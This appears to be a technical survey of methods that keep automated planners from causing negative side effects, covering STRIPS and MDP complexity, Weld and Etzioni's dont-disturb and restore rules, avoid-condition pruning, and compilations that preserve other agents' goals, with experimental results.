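# Avoiding negative side effects in automated planning: computing cost and human judgement of plans

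## What planners do and what counts as a side effect

Automated planning is the part of artificial intelligence that deals with choosing actions in advance. A planner is a program that takes a model of the world and a goal and finds actions that lead from the present state to the goal. The people who write the goal rarely include everything they care about, so these actions can reach the goal but damage something nobody thought to mention. Researchers call such damage a negative side effect.

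*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) gives the standard example. A designer wants a robot to move a box across a room, and a vase of water stands in its path. If the robot earns reward only for moving the box, it will probably knock the vase over, even without a malfunction. An objective that covers only the box ranks "box moved, vase whole" equal to "box moved, vase broken", so breaking the vase becomes the better plan if it saves even one step.

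The designer can add a penalty for breaking the vase, but Amodei and colleagues point out that the robot might also short out an electrical socket or damage the walls, and that it may not be feasible to list every disruption beforehand. In *AI Safety Gridworlds*, Leike, Martic and colleagues (2017) describe what people want from such a robot as the goal plus implicit safety constraints, such as not scratching the furniture or bumping into anyone.

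*Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems* (Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Kamar, 2021) describes two real cases of side effects from robot vacuum cleaners. One in Florida ran over animal faeces and kept cleaning, smearing the mess around the house. Another in South Korea locked onto the hair of a woman asleep on the floor, a problem that came to light only once the product was in use in Asia.

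### Classical planning

The simplest kind of planning problem assumes that every action has one certain outcome. The usual format is STRIPS, which dates from a 1971 planner at the Stanford Research Institute. Klassen, McIlraith and colleagues (2022), in *Planning to Avoid Side Effects*, give the standard definition, which has four parts:

- a finite set of features, each true or false (the planning literature calls them fluents);
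- an initial state, given as the set of features that are true at the start;
- a set of actions, each with a list of preconditions, a list of features it adds (makes true) and a list it deletes (makes false);
- a goal, given as a set of features that must be true at the end.

Suppose a robot in a flat has to push a box from the kitchen to the study. Four features describe the flat: box in kitchen, box in lounge, box in study, and vase intact. At the start, the box is in the kitchen and the vase is intact. The goal is "box in study", and the robot has three possible actions.

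| Action | Precondition | Adds | Deletes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Push through the passage | box in kitchen | box in study | box in kitchen, vase intact |
| Push to the lounge | box in kitchen | box in lounge | box in kitchen |
| Push from lounge to study | box in lounge | box in study | box in lounge |

An action is available when all its preconditions hold. Carrying it out deletes and adds the features specified for that action and leaves the rest of the state unchanged. A plan is a sequence of actions that ends in a goal state, which is any state that contains the goal features, whatever else it contains. A plan can therefore reach the goal whether or not it breaks the vase. Two plans solve the problem, one with a single push through the passage and the other with two pushes through the lounge. A planner that looks for the shortest plan returns the one-push plan, which breaks the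 vase.

### Markov decision processes

Real pushes slip and stick, so a fixed list of actions is often not enough. A Markov decision process (MDP) has states, actions, a probability for each outcome of each action, and a cost or reward for acting. Its solution is a policy, a rule that gives an action for every state. Littman, Dean and Kaelbling (1995), in *On the Complexity of Solving Markov Decision Problems*, work with costs. The lowest expected total cost *V* from a state *s* then satisfies an equation due to Richard Bellman:

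*V*(*s*) = min over actions *a* of [ *c*(*s*, *a*) + γ Σ *p*(*s′* | *s*, *a*) *V*(*s′*) ]

Here *c* is the immediate cost, *p* is the probability of reaching state *s′*, and γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1 that makes later costs count for less. The best policy takes the action that gives the minimum in each state.

Suppose that in the flat each push costs 1, γ is 0.95, and a push through the passage breaks the vase three times in ten. Once the box is in the study, no further cost arises, whether or not the vase is broken. The passage then costs 1 in total and the lounge route costs 1 + 0.95 = 1.95. The chance of breakage doesn't affect either total, so the policy would be the same if the vase broke every time. If breaking the vase incurs a penalty *x* at the moment of breakage, the passage costs 1 + 0.3*x*, and the lounge route becomes better once *x* exceeds about 3.2. A fairly small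 penalty would therefore save the vase, but someone has to think of including it.

### How the work grows

The flat has four yes/no features, which give 2⁴ = 16 possible states, though the robot can reach only four of them (the box is never in two rooms at once). Each additional feature doubles the number of states, so twenty features give about a million and forty give about 1.1 trillion. A planner can take account of side effects on the rug, the socket and the wall only if its model has features for them, and adding those three features multiplies the number of states by eight.

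Liberatore (2004) notes that an explicit description of a state space, which lists every state, is always exponential in the number of state variables, so people use succinct descriptions instead. STRIPS is succinct, as is a factored MDP, which describes each state by its feature values. The planning problem is not necessarily easy to solve just because its description is short.

*The Computational Complexity of Propositional STRIPS Planning* (Bylander, 1994) proved that deciding whether a classical planning problem has any plan is PSPACE-complete. PSPACE contains the problems that a program can solve using memory polynomial in the size of the input, with no limit on time, and the PSPACE-complete problems are the hardest of these. The result holds even if each action has at most two preconditions and two effects. Deciding whether there is a plan of at most a given length is also PSPACE-complete.

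Bylander shows that the problem fits in PSPACE with a procedure that needs little memory but can take a very long time. To find out whether a plan of at most *N* actions links two states, the program tries every possible halfway state and, for each one, tests both halves the same way with *N*/2 actions. A shortest plan never visits a state twice, so with forty features it has fewer than 2⁴⁰ actions, and forty halvings bring it down to a single action. The program needs to hold only about forty halfway states at once, at forty bits each, or about 200 bytes. But at each of the forty levels it may have to try 1.1 trillion candidates.

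Even problems with very simple actions can require long plans. Edelkamp, Fink and colleagues (2026), in *Intermediate Results on the Complexity of STRIPS¹₁*, study actions with one precondition and one effect, a case whose exact complexity is still open. With five features, they found a problem whose shortest plan takes 29 actions and passes through 30 of the 32 states. With six features, the longest such plan takes 39 actions, and proving that no problem needs more took about two weeks on one processor core. These results all concern the worst case. Bylander deliberately leaves aside the heuristic methods that practical planners depend on, which solve most instances quickly but fail on some.

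MDPs look easier to solve at first. The Bellman equation can be written as a linear program (an optimisation problem with linear constraints) with one variable per state and one constraint per state-action pair. Littman and colleagues conclude that an MDP can be solved in time polynomial in the number of states, the number of actions and the number of bits in the probabilities and costs. Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis (1987) showed in *The Complexity of Markov Decision Processes* that the problem is among the hardest of those solvable in polynomial time. Highly parallel algorithms for it therefore most likely do not exist, which would limit the benefit of extra processors.

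Linear programs can now be solved without the dependence on bits. Kalai (2026) reports in *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False and Other Big News* that OpenAI released a strongly polynomial algorithm for linear programming on 24 November 2026. Huiberts explains in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!* that with the earlier polynomial-time methods, the bound on the number of arithmetic operations grew with the length of the numbers in the input. Littman and colleagues had already observed that a strongly polynomial algorithm for linear programs would yield one for MDPs, so MDPs can now be solved in strongly polynomial time too.

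The number of states is still exponential in the number of features. Policy iteration, a common way of solving MDPs, evaluates the current policy at each step by solving a system of equations, which takes time that grows with the cube of the number of states. For forty features, that cube is about 10³⁶. Cleverer algorithms can exploit structure in particular problems. In general, though, according to *Complexity of finite-horizon Markov decision process problems*, computing the optimal policy for a very succinctly described system provably takes more than polynomial time in the size of the description.

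### Two definitions of a side effect

Klassen and colleagues define a side effect as any change to the state that the plan causes and the goal does not explicitly prescribe. In STRIPS, a program can count side effects by comparing the first state with the last. The passage plan has two: the vase is no longer intact, and the box is no longer in the kitchen. The lounge plan has only the second. The box leaves the kitchen under every plan, so counting that change does not affect the comparison, though it seems odd to count something that moving the box to the study requires.

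Under this definition, a change can be a side effect whether or not anyone minds it. Klassen and colleagues give the example of a plan that leaves a robot with a screwdriver, which may suit the robot but inconvenience everyone else who needs it. They identify harmful changes by checking which goals other agents can no longer reach. There is some reason to be wary of all changes, however. Amodei and colleagues expect side effects to be negative on average, since they disturb a status quo that may reflect human preferences. They also concede that a side effect everyone likes need not be avoided.

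In *Avoiding Negative Side Effects of Autonomous Systems in the Open World*, Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein (2022) define negative side effects as "undesired, unmodeled effects" that occur in addition to the intended ones. Their example is a robot that dirties a rug by pushing a box over it, because its designers overlooked how this would affect the rug.

Each definition covers cases that the other leaves out. If the lounge of the flat has a rug that is missing from the model, only one definition covers what the robot does to it. If the robot leaves open a door that the model includes, and this bothers nobody, only the other definition counts the open door as a side effect.

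| Event | Unprescribed change to the modelled state | Undesired and unmodelled effect |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The vase breaks (the model has a vase feature) | yes | no |
| The rug gets dirty (the model has no rug feature) | no | yes |
| The door stays open and nobody minds | yes | no |

Read literally, the second definition does not count the broken vase as a side effect, because the breakage is in the action's delete list. I doubt anyone intends this.

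The same three researchers loosen the wording in their 2021 survey, dropping "unmodeled" and keeping only "undesired". Klassen, McIlraith and Muise (2022), in *An AI Safety Threat from Learned Planning Models*, redefine a side effect as a change in the real world, so the dirty rug counts even though the model cannot predict it. The resulting definitions are similar. A side effect is any change that carrying out the plan causes and that is not part of the goal, and it is negative when the people or agents affected do not want it.

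The old disagreement still matters for the choice of method. If the model includes the relevant feature, a program can find the change by comparing states, and the only remaining question is whether anyone objects to it. If the feature is missing, the comparison won't reveal the change, and the information has to come from outside the model. Some cases fall in between. In the box-pushing experiments of Saisubramanian and colleagues, the state records what surface the robot is on, but the model attaches no penalty to pushing a box across it. Because the surface is recorded, the robot can learn a penalty from feedback.

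The problem has often gone unnoticed in hand-built models, because the person who wrote the goal usually wrote the features too, and included only those the task needed. Klassen and colleagues expect this to change with models learned from data. Such a model may have many features, including the vase, while the person stating the goal may never have seen the list or may assume that the planner will apply common sense.

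### Avoidable and unavoidable, mild and catastrophic

Saisubramanian and colleagues call a negative side effect avoidable if some policy completes the task with zero probability of causing it, and unavoidable otherwise. A side effect is therefore unavoidable even if the safest policy has only a one-in-a-million chance of causing it. The classification also depends on the surroundings. Breaking the vase is avoidable in the flat, but becomes unavoidable if someone locks the lounge.

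A planner can sometimes avoid any one of several side effects but not all of them together. If a robot moving a box must either take the passage and break a vase or go through the lounge and dirty a rug, someone has to decide which matters more, or whether the box should stay where it is.

Side effects range in severity from those people can ignore to failures that call for taking the system out of service. Saisubramanian and colleagues put a self-driving car that misses a construction worker's hand signals at the severe end. A car that splashes pedestrians by driving fast through puddles falls in the middle, where they suspect many cases lie. If every road to the destination has puddles, the passenger may well accept some splashing. Similarly, someone whose robot would take ten times longer to go round the rug might prefer a little dirt on it. Such trade-offs don't make sense for catastrophic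 effects, and a planner that finds one unavoidable should stop and report it.

Only people can supply these judgements, and their time is limited. Klassen and colleagues find that existing methods either scale poorly or require too much human effort. The amounts of computation and human judgement needed can grow at very different rates. Asking a person whether the robot may change each of forty features takes forty answers. This works only if each answer holds regardless of the other features. If opening the door is fine unless the cat is in the room, the answers must cover combinations of features, of which there are 1.1 trillion.

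## Rules stated in advance: Weld and Etzioni's safe planner and its successors

The most direct way to protect the vase is to give the planner a rule against breaking it. In *The First Law of Robotics*, Weld and Etzioni (1994) worked out how a classical planner could follow such rules with a reasonable amount of computation. The title refers to science fiction writer Isaac Asimov's first law, which forbids robots to harm people. In their main example, a user tells a software agent to bring disk use below 90%, which it does by deleting irreplaceable files that nobody had copied to tape.

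Weld and Etzioni rejected two approaches that were more ambitious but intractable. The first was to use a utility function, which scores every state of the world. The planner then has to search for the best plan, which in the worst case means examining every possible plan. The second was to require a logical proof that each action is harmless. They settled for a restricted kind of rule that an ordinary planner can check while it builds a plan. The planner still needs a complete and correct description of the initial state, actions with predictable results, and a world that nobody else changes.

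### Dont-disturb and restore

The rule dont-disturb(*C*) forbids the planner to make the condition *C* false wherever it was true at the start. *C* can contain variables that stand for any object, so one rule can cover every file on a disk. Let *W*₀ be the initial state, *W*ⱼ the state after the *j*-th action, and *Cθ* the condition with particular objects in place of its variables. A plan satisfies the rule if, for every step *j* and every choice of objects *θ*,

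if *Cθ* is true in *W*₀, then *Cθ* is true in *W*ⱼ.

For the disk, the condition is "*f* is on tape or *f* is a file". Deleting a file makes this condition false only if the file has no tape copy.

A violation of a dont-disturb rule doesn't count if it already exists at the start. If a rule protects all of a user's files from being read by others and one of them is already readable, the planner may leave it that way. A plan with no actions therefore satisfies every dont-disturb rule, so any set of these rules is mutually consistent. For example, "every door is open" and "every door is shut" would contradict each other as requirements on a house, but as dont-disturb rules they mean that open doors stay open and shut doors stay shut. For ordinary constraints, which a plan must make true over some period, no algorithm can decide in general whether a set is consistent. People can add dont-disturb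 rules without checking them against the old ones, though each new rule may make more goals unreachable.

The weaker rule restore(*C*) applies only to the final state. If *C* was true at the start, it must be true at the end, unless the goal requires it to be false. An agent with the rule restore("*f* is compressed") may unpack old mail files to search them, but should compress them again afterwards.

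Weld and Etzioni rank dont-disturb above the user's goal and restore below it. An agent that can free disk space only by destroying files that have no copy should therefore refuse, but it should carry out a command even if doing so means leaving one file unpacked. *Augmenting Markov Decision Processes with Advising* proposes a more graded order for MDPs. The planner first avoids forbidden actions, then balances reaching its goals against avoiding forbidden states, and only then considers states that the advice marks as desired or undesired. It may therefore enter a forbidden state to reach a goal, whereas a dont-disturb rule never allows such a trade-off.

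### Deleting paper.tex

Suppose the planner considers the command `rm paper.tex`, which deletes a file that has no tape copy. Before adding any action to a plan, the planner checks each of its effects against every rule and works out when the effect would break the rule. The rule requires paper.tex to be "on tape or a file". The command makes the second half false, so it breaks the rule exactly when paper.tex is not on tape. The planner now has four possible repairs.

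| Repair | What the planner does | Result for paper.tex |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Disavow | accepts the action because its effect was already true at the start | fails, since paper.tex existed at the start |
| Confront | if the effect occurs only under some condition, makes that condition false beforehand | fails, since `rm` deletes the file unconditionally |
| Evade | makes sure that another part of the rule holds after the action | works, if the planner can put the file on tape |
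| Refuse | drops the action and looks for another way to the goal | always possible, but paper.tex stays on the disk |

Disavowing would work for a temporary file that the planner had created earlier in the plan. Confronting would help in the flat if pushing the box through the passage broke the vase only when the vase stood on the floor. The planner could then make sure the vase was on a shelf before pushing the box.

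To evade the violation, the planner reasons backwards through the action, which is called regression. Paper.tex must be on tape after the deletion, and since `rm` doesn't write to the tape, it must be there before the deletion too. The planner therefore makes "paper.tex is on tape" a subgoal, archives the file and then deletes it. If there is no tape drive, the subgoal fails and the planner has to reject the deletion. It can still look for other files to delete, and it refuses the user's request only if nothing else frees enough space.

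### What the checks cost

Comparing one action with one rule takes time proportional to *e* × *c*, where *e* is the number of effects and *c* is the number of elementary conditions in the rule. Checking an action with five effects against fifty rules of two conditions each takes about 500 comparisons. Setting up the repairs also takes little computation. Disavowing, for instance, takes time linear in the size of the initial state, and refusing takes constant time.

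The effect on the search as a whole is harder to predict. Each refusal leaves the planner with fewer options, which may speed it up. But if the short plans break rules, the planner has to search much deeper for a safe one, or may never stop. Confronting and evading add subgoals without removing any options. Weld and Etzioni note that safe planning can be written as a standard planning problem, so Bylander's worst case still applies. Adding rules leaves the problem in PSPACE but does not make it easy.

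The check may overestimate the danger when the planner postpones choices, for example when it has decided to delete a file but not yet which one. The resulting plans are still safe, but the planner may miss a safe plan. Weld and Etzioni believe that a check without this defect would take exponential time in the worst case.

### Cleaning up and its failures

Restore rules need a different procedure because they allow a temporary mess. The planner first finds a plan that reaches the goal and obeys all dont-disturb rules, ignoring the restore rules. It then finds each restore condition that the plan's actions upset and adds the original condition as a cleanup goal. Cleanup actions can cause new messes, such as crumbs that fall from the counter onto a clean floor, so the planner has to check these actions too. If it runs out of ways to meet a cleanup goal, it abandons that goal and tries the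 next.

The flat from the previous section shows how this can fail. Suppose the only rule is restore("the vase is intact"). In the first phase, the planner picks the passage because that plan has a single push, and the vase breaks. No action mends a vase, so in the second phase the planner gives up on restoring it. The lounge route would have satisfied the rule, but the planner chose the passage before considering the rule. It could revise the first phase whenever the second fails, but Weld and Etzioni warn that this may lead to a search through every way of reaching the goal. With dont-disturb in place of restore, the planner would have rejected the passage at once.

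Weld and Etzioni did not run into this failure in the cases they investigated. They explain this by noting that most actions on computers and in kitchens are reversible, and by conjecturing that a planner can usually meet cleanup goals in any order without undoing its earlier work. Where both hold, the extra work grows only linearly with the number of cleanup goals, and so with the length of the original plan. But the damage people worry about most tends to be irreversible, so restore is best kept for things like drawers and compressed files.

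### Violations that can no longer be avoided

A planner can reach a state without breaking any rule, even though every route from that state to the goal breaks one. Detecting such states early saves time, and *Classical Planning with Avoid Conditions* (Steinmetz, Hoffmann and colleagues, 2022) develops two ways to do it.

Their rules are avoid conditions, which are formulas that must be false in every state of the plan, including the first. In a fridge-repair task, for example, one avoid condition is that a compressor moves while one of its screws is still fastened. Unlike dont-disturb, an avoid condition applies regardless of the initial state, so if it forbids readable files and a single file is readable at the start, no plan is permitted. Avoid conditions can also contradict one another, so that together they rule out every state.

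The first method learns traps, which are sets of states from which the planner cannot reach the goal without a violation. One of the test problems involves hiring cave divers, where hiring one diver can exclude another. Suppose the goal requires both A and B, and each excludes the other. A state where A is hired and B is not breaks no rule, but the goal still requires B, and hiring B would break a rule. When the search reaches such a dead end, the program starts with a fact that conflicts with the goal ("B is not hired") and adds facts from that state ("A is hired") until together they define a trap. The planner can then discard every state that contains both facts. With forty yes/no features, this trap covers 2³⁸ states, or about 275 billion.

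The program can also build traps before the search, by starting with all combinations of *k* facts and removing those that are not part of a trap. Forty yes/no features give 3,120 combinations of two facts, 79,040 of three and about 1.5 million of four. In the experiments, setting *k* to four or more often required too much computation.

The second method merges states into blocks and looks for routes between the blocks. Take three features *x*, *y* and *z*, all false at first, with *z* as the goal. One action makes *y* true, another needs *y* and makes *x* true, and a third needs *x* and makes *z* true. The avoid condition is *y*, so no permitted plan exists. If states that differ only in *x* share a block, the third action seems to lead straight from the start to the goal. The program tries this route in the real model and finds that the action isn't available, because *x* is false, so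 it splits the starting block by the value of *x*. Every remaining route passes through a block in which *y* is true, which proves that the goal can't be reached without making *y* true.

Steinmetz and colleagues compared these methods with two simpler ones. Compilation rewrites the rules as part of an ordinary planning problem, for example by adding preconditions to every action. Simple pruning discards a state only once it breaks a rule. The table shows how many problems each method solved within 30 minutes. The program in the last column starts with two-fact traps and learns more during the search. It did best or tied for best on all three tasks.

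| Task | Problems | Best compilation | Simple pruning | Pruning with traps |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Find any permitted plan | 573 | 152 | 271 | 279 |
| Find the cheapest permitted plan | 573 | 110 | 192 | 198 |
| Prove that no permitted plan exists | 290 | 65 | 83 | 139 |

Looking ahead adds very little when a permitted plan exists. In the fridge problems and two others, every state from which a violation is unavoidable already contains one, so there is nothing to predict. Looking ahead helps much more when no permitted plan exists, and the planner should then tell the user that it can't reach the goal without breaking the rules. For the cave divers, simple pruning proved 7 of 20 problems impossible, and two-fact traps proved all 20 impossible. Merging states was less useful. Its best version proved 101 of the 290 problems impossible, but on solvable problems all versions did worse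 overall than simple pruning because building the blocks took too much of the time.

Compilation did badly partly because the planner converted the rules into preconditions, which can make a complicated rule exponentially longer. *Two Constraint Compilation Methods for Lifted Planning* (Mantenoglou, Bonassi and colleagues, 2025) addresses a related source of growth. Compilers usually write out a separate action for each combination of objects, so "pick up block *x* with block *y* on top" becomes 9,900 actions for a hundred blocks. The paper's two compilers keep each action in its general form. One gives each action a precondition ensuring that the rule will hold afterwards, using the same regression as Weld and Etzioni's evade. The other lets a violation happen and then blocks all further actions.

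The compiled problems had on average 7 or 8 actions, compared with about 21,000 under the older method. This made little difference to the number of problems solved. Out of 280 test problems, the planner solved 238 and 246 with the new compilers and 245 with the old one. The old compiler was the best on problems with hundreds of rules, because it changes only the few specific actions that a rule affects. A serious attempt to list everything a household robot must not do would probably run to hundreds of rules.

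### Uncertain outcomes and unreliable observations

If an action can have several outcomes, a state is safe only if some policy avoids failure whichever outcomes occur. The same idea appears in reinforcement learning, where *Viability of Future Actions* (2025) calls a state unviable if failure is inevitable from there, even when nothing has gone wrong yet. Schmalz and Jain (2026), in *Algorithms for Deciding the Safety of States in Fully Observable Non-deterministic Problems*, compare three ways of determining whether a state is safe.

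An existing depth-first method is fast on many problems but can take time exponential in the number of states. In one family of examples, a problem with 82 states has 2⁴⁰ paths, about 1.1 trillion, and the method has to follow them all. An alternative method works backwards from the failure states, marking each state in which every action might lead to a marked one. Its running time is linear in the number of transitions, but in practice it ran out of memory while listing the failure states, because there are exponentially many of them.

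Schmalz and Jain's own algorithm starts with some policy, tries to prove it safe, and changes it only where it finds an unsafe state. Its worst-case running time is polynomial in the number of states, and in the best case it visits only the states that a small safe policy needs. It decided almost all the test cases within a second, including problems with up to 80 integer variables. This speed depends on the problem, which often has a safe policy close by, such as a loop that the agent can repeat forever. The test also checks only whether the agent can avoid failure, so a robot that never moves the box may pass it.

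Weld and Etzioni's most important open question was how to relax the assumptions of a static world and complete information. *Trustworthy agentic lunar robotics* (2026) tests a simulated rover whose plans come from a foundation model, a large general-purpose AI model that can make mistakes. The rover carries out a restricted action only after observing that the action is permitted, so the safety guarantee depends on reliable observations but not on a reliable planner. With reliable observations, the rover took no hazardous action in 21,000 trials, even at settings where every record it held was false or every plan with an irreversible action was faulty. When observations could be wrong, hazardous actions occurred in 2 of 1,000 trials at one error rate and 4 of 1,000 at twice that rate.

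### The work of writing rules

These experiments measure how well programs follow rules, but they hardly test whether people can write the right ones. Steinmetz and colleagues took some of their avoid conditions from existing planning problems, where experts had already written them into the actions. A program generated the others by forbidding combinations of roads. Mantenoglou and colleagues also generated their constraints automatically.

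*Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World* (2011) describes software assistants that a research group used for over six months. Users could set rules that forbade or required particular actions. When users can require actions, the rules are no longer guaranteed to be consistent, because one user can require what another forbids.

Rules with variables help keep human effort fairly low because the number of rules grows with the kinds of harm, not the number of objects. One rule protects ten thousand files as easily as ten. Users may also be able to state rules in ordinary language. *LexiCon* (2025), a benchmark for language models, phrases constraints such as "always" and "at most once" this way, and a program checks the resulting plans. *Using large language models for embodied planning introduces systematic safety risks* (2026) also uses a program to check robot plans, with a counter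 in the formal model that goes up each time a plan triggers a danger. In both cases, the program can check only the constraints and dangers in the formal model.

Software can help people find gaps in what they have written. In *Planning Task Shielding*, Pozanco, Totis and colleagues (2026) give the planner a forbidden state as its goal, so any plan it finds reveals a flaw. In their example, an office workflow should never both approve an application and escalate it. The planner finds a sequence that does both: submit, escalate, approve. Fixing such flaws by hand can create new ones elsewhere, so their programs search for a small set of changes to the actions that makes the forbidden state unreachable.

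The fastest program repaired all 90 test problems, though on the artificial ones it made about 48% more changes than necessary. The other programs produced some strange repairs, such as adding the precondition that a block must stand on itself, which permanently disables the action. The definition of a repair doesn't require that the workflow can still do its job, so a change that prevents it from ever approving anything would also count as a repair. People have to specify the forbidden state and review the repairs.

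All of these methods still need a person to foresee the harm. People often leave side effects out of their goals, as Klassen and colleagues note, and the same people would be writing the rules. Even a rule that covers the right objects can fail to prevent harm. Suppose the tape holds last month's version of paper.tex. The condition "on tape" is true, so the planner is allowed to delete the file, and a month of work with it. To prevent this, someone has to think of adding a feature for "changed since the last backup" and then rewrite the rule.

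Protecting everything by default doesn't solve the problem either. With a dont-disturb rule for every feature, the robot in the flat could not move the box out of the kitchen. A restore rule for every feature would let it move the box, but the two-phase planner would still send it through the passage, breaking the vase.

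## Keeping other agents able to reach their goals

The restore rule in the last section failed to save the vase because the planner chose a route before checking what it would damage. A planner can avoid this mistake by comparing whole plans and choosing the one with the fewest side effects. Klassen and colleagues worked out how to do this with existing classical planners. Their method works without a specific rule about vases, but for its more useful versions someone has to list what other agents might want to do.

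### Three ways to count

The simplest measure is the number of feature changes that aren't part of the goal, which is two for the passage and one for the lounge. A feature-preserving plan has the fewest such changes. A broken vase and a moved cushion count equally unless someone gives them different weights.

For the other two measures, Klassen and colleagues assume that several agents share a space and take turns. The acting agent carries out its whole plan before another agent (or the same one again) pursues a goal of its own. They compare this to roommates who cook separately in one kitchen and should each leave it usable for the next.

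One of these measures counts blocked goals. Someone supplies a list *H* of pairs, each made up of a goal *g* and an agent *i* that might pursue it, with a weight *w*(*g*, *i*). A plan blocks the pair if agent *i* could have reached *g* from the initial state using its own actions, but can't reach it from the state in which the plan ends. The plan's score is then

score = Σ *w*(*g*, *i*), summed over the pairs in *H* that the plan blocks.

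If all weights are 1, the score is the number of blocked goals. A goal-preserving plan has the lowest possible score.

The other measure counts blocked plans. Each goal on the list now comes with a particular plan, which is blocked if the agent can no longer reach the goal by following it. Blocking a goal blocks every plan for it, but a plan can be blocked while the goal stays reachable some other way. This still matters, because the agent has to plan again and may not know that anything has changed.

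Suppose a person plans to open a door, walk through it and take a book, but the robot has already left the door open. *Planning to Avoid Side Effects (Preliminary Report)*, by Klassen and McIlraith, required the whole plan to work from its first step. The open door would count as harm, since nobody can open a door that is already open. The later version lets the person start at any step from which the rest of the plan works, so the open door does not count as harm.

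### The truck, the beaver and the raccoon

In the main example, a robot truck on a small grid has to reach a factory. It leaks oil on every cell it touches, and animals can't enter an oily cell. A beaver may want to reach a tree or some wood, and a raccoon may want to wash its hands in a fountain. The truck can clean up to three cells on its way, but it would have to clean four to keep all three goals reachable.

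| The truck's plan | Goals blocked | Animals' plans blocked |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Drive straight to the factory | 3 | 3 |
| Clean the way to the tree and the wood | 1 (fountain) | 1 |
| Clean the way to the tree and the fountain | 1 (wood) | 2 |

The two cleaning plans block the same number of goals. Under the last one, the raccoon can still reach the fountain, but only by a different path, so its original plan fails. The beaver's plan for the wood fails too. A planner that minimises blocked plans therefore chooses the other cleaning plan, which leaves the raccoon unable to reach the fountain.

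Counting changed features works badly here because every clean cell counts the same, whether or not an animal needs to cross it. The feature-preserving plan changes 13 features, compared with 17 for the direct route, but it still blocks all three goals.

Weights can also decide between the two cleaning plans. Klassen and colleagues suggest weighting each agent's goal by the probability that the agent will pursue it next, so that the best plan is the one least likely to block whoever acts next. Suppose the probabilities are 0.5 for the fountain, 0.3 for the wood and 0.2 for the tree. Giving up the fountain then has a 0.5 chance of blocking the next agent, and giving up the wood has a 0.3 chance, so the truck should clean the raccoon's way. Alternatively, the weights can express how important it is to keep an option open, even if nobody is likely to use it.

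### Turning side effects into costs

Many existing planners can find the cheapest plan when each action has a cost. Klassen and colleagues therefore compile the problem so that the cost of a plan equals its side effects. They build on a technique by Keyder and Geffner for goals that a planner should meet if it can. For counting features, the compiled problem works as follows:

1. The ordinary actions cost nothing, and the planner can use them only until it uses a new action called *end*.
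2. *End* requires the original goal to be true. After it, the modelled world no longer changes.
3. For each feature outside the goal, the planner then has to use one of two checking actions. One is free and requires the feature to have its original value. The other costs 1 and requires the feature to have changed.
4. The new goal is to have used *end* and checked every feature.

In the flat, the two routes come out like this:

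| | Passage | Lounge |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pushing the box | 0 | 0 |
| Check "box in kitchen" | 1 | 1 |
| Check "box in lounge" | 0 | 0 |
| Check "vase intact" | 1 | 0 |
| Total cost | 2 | 1 |

The lowest-cost plan goes through the lounge, and the robot carries out only the steps before *end*. Because pushing has zero cost, the planner would also accept a detour of a thousand pushes to preserve a single feature. Klassen and colleagues list the trade-off between a plan's cost and its side effects as future work.

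The planner could check forty features in about 8 × 10⁴⁷ orders, all with the same result, so the compilation fixes one order in advance. *Planning with Minimal Disruption* (2025) describes a similar compilation, which also checks for changed features after the planner reaches the goal.

The program counts blocked plans using regression, the same backwards reasoning that led Weld and Etzioni's planner to archive paper.tex. Suppose the beaver's plan for the tree has three moves. The plan still works if the beaver is already at the tree, if it is one move away and the last cell is clear, if it is two moves away and the last two cells are clear, or if it is at the start and all three are clear. The program works out these conditions beforehand and adds a free checking action for each. If none of them holds, the planner must use an action that costs the weight of the pair. A plan with *m* steps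 needs *m* + 1 free checks, and the planner never has to search for a route for the beaver.

Counting blocked goals is harder because another agent may reach its goal by any plan. The planner has to find one, so the compiled problem also includes the other agents' actions. These actions change the state, so the planner has to start each goal's check from the state the robot left behind. Suppose one egg is left in a kitchen shared by two roommates, and only one of them will cook next. Either could make an omelette, so the robot has blocked neither goal. If the planner used the egg when checking the first roommate's goal and didn't reset the state, it would wrongly count the second roommate's goal as blocked.

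The compilation does this with two more actions. *Clone* takes the place of *end* and saves the value of every feature. *Reset* restores the saved values and gives one agent the turn. For the plan that saves the tree and the fountain, the planner produces this sequence:

1. The truck drives to the factory, cleaning three cells. *Clone* saves the state.
2. *Reset*. The beaver walks to the tree. The check is free.
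3. *Reset*. The planner gives up on the wood and pays 1.
4. *Reset*. The raccoon walks to the fountain. The check is free.

Only the truck's part takes place. The animals' walks are there to prove that the routes are open.

Saving a copy of the state roughly doubles the number of features. With forty features, ten goals and three agents, the compiled problem has 95 features. Klassen and McIlraith's earlier version kept a separate copy for each goal and would need 451. However, the newer version's *clone* and *reset* have conditional effects, which depend on the current state, and some planners can't handle those.

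### What the planners achieved and how long they took

Klassen and colleagues tested the compilations on the wildlife example and on three domains from planning competitions. In zenotravel, aircraft carry passengers. In floortile, robots paint patterns on a floor and can't stand on painted tiles. In storage, hoists move crates into depots. *Planning to Avoid Side Effects (Technical Appendix)*, by Klassen, McIlraith and colleagues, treats each aircraft, robot or hoist as a separate agent.

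For standard planning and the first two compilations, they used LM-Cut, a configuration of the planning system Fast Downward that finds an optimal plan. The goal compilation has conditional effects, so for that they used another configuration, LAMA, and let it run to completion. All weights were 1.

There were twelve problems, two of which repeat a storage problem with extra objects. Adding up the results for the other ten gives these totals:

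| Method | Features changed | Plans blocked (of 52) | Goals blocked (of 27) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Standard planning | 77 | 40 | 6 |
| Fewest features changed | 50 | 33 | 4 |
| Fewest plans blocked | not reported | 11 | not reported |
| Fewest goals blocked | not reported | not reported | 1 |

Changing fewer features helped the other agents only a little. In one floortile problem, the feature-preserving plan changed two features instead of six but blocked a goal that the standard plan had left reachable. Directly preserving the other agents' plans or goals worked much better, but the evidence on goals is limited because standard planning blocked no goals in seven of the ten problems. Klassen and colleagues find it difficult to draw conclusions about plan quality because so much depends on the domain, such as how many of its actions are irreversible.

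The next table shows planning times in seconds, not counting the time for compilation.

| Problem | Standard | Features | Plans | Goals |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wildlife | 0.5 | 20.2 | 6.5 | 38.0 |
| Zenotravel a | 0.5 | 10.6 | 9.5 | 23.3 |
| Floortile c | 0.5 | 18.5 | 4.9 | 97.2 |
| Storage c | 0.4 | 7.0 | 5.7 | 16.2 |
| Storage c, objects doubled | 0.4 | 44.0 | 48.8 | 21.0 |
| Storage c, objects tripled | 0.4 | 163.5 | 159.3 | 53.7 |

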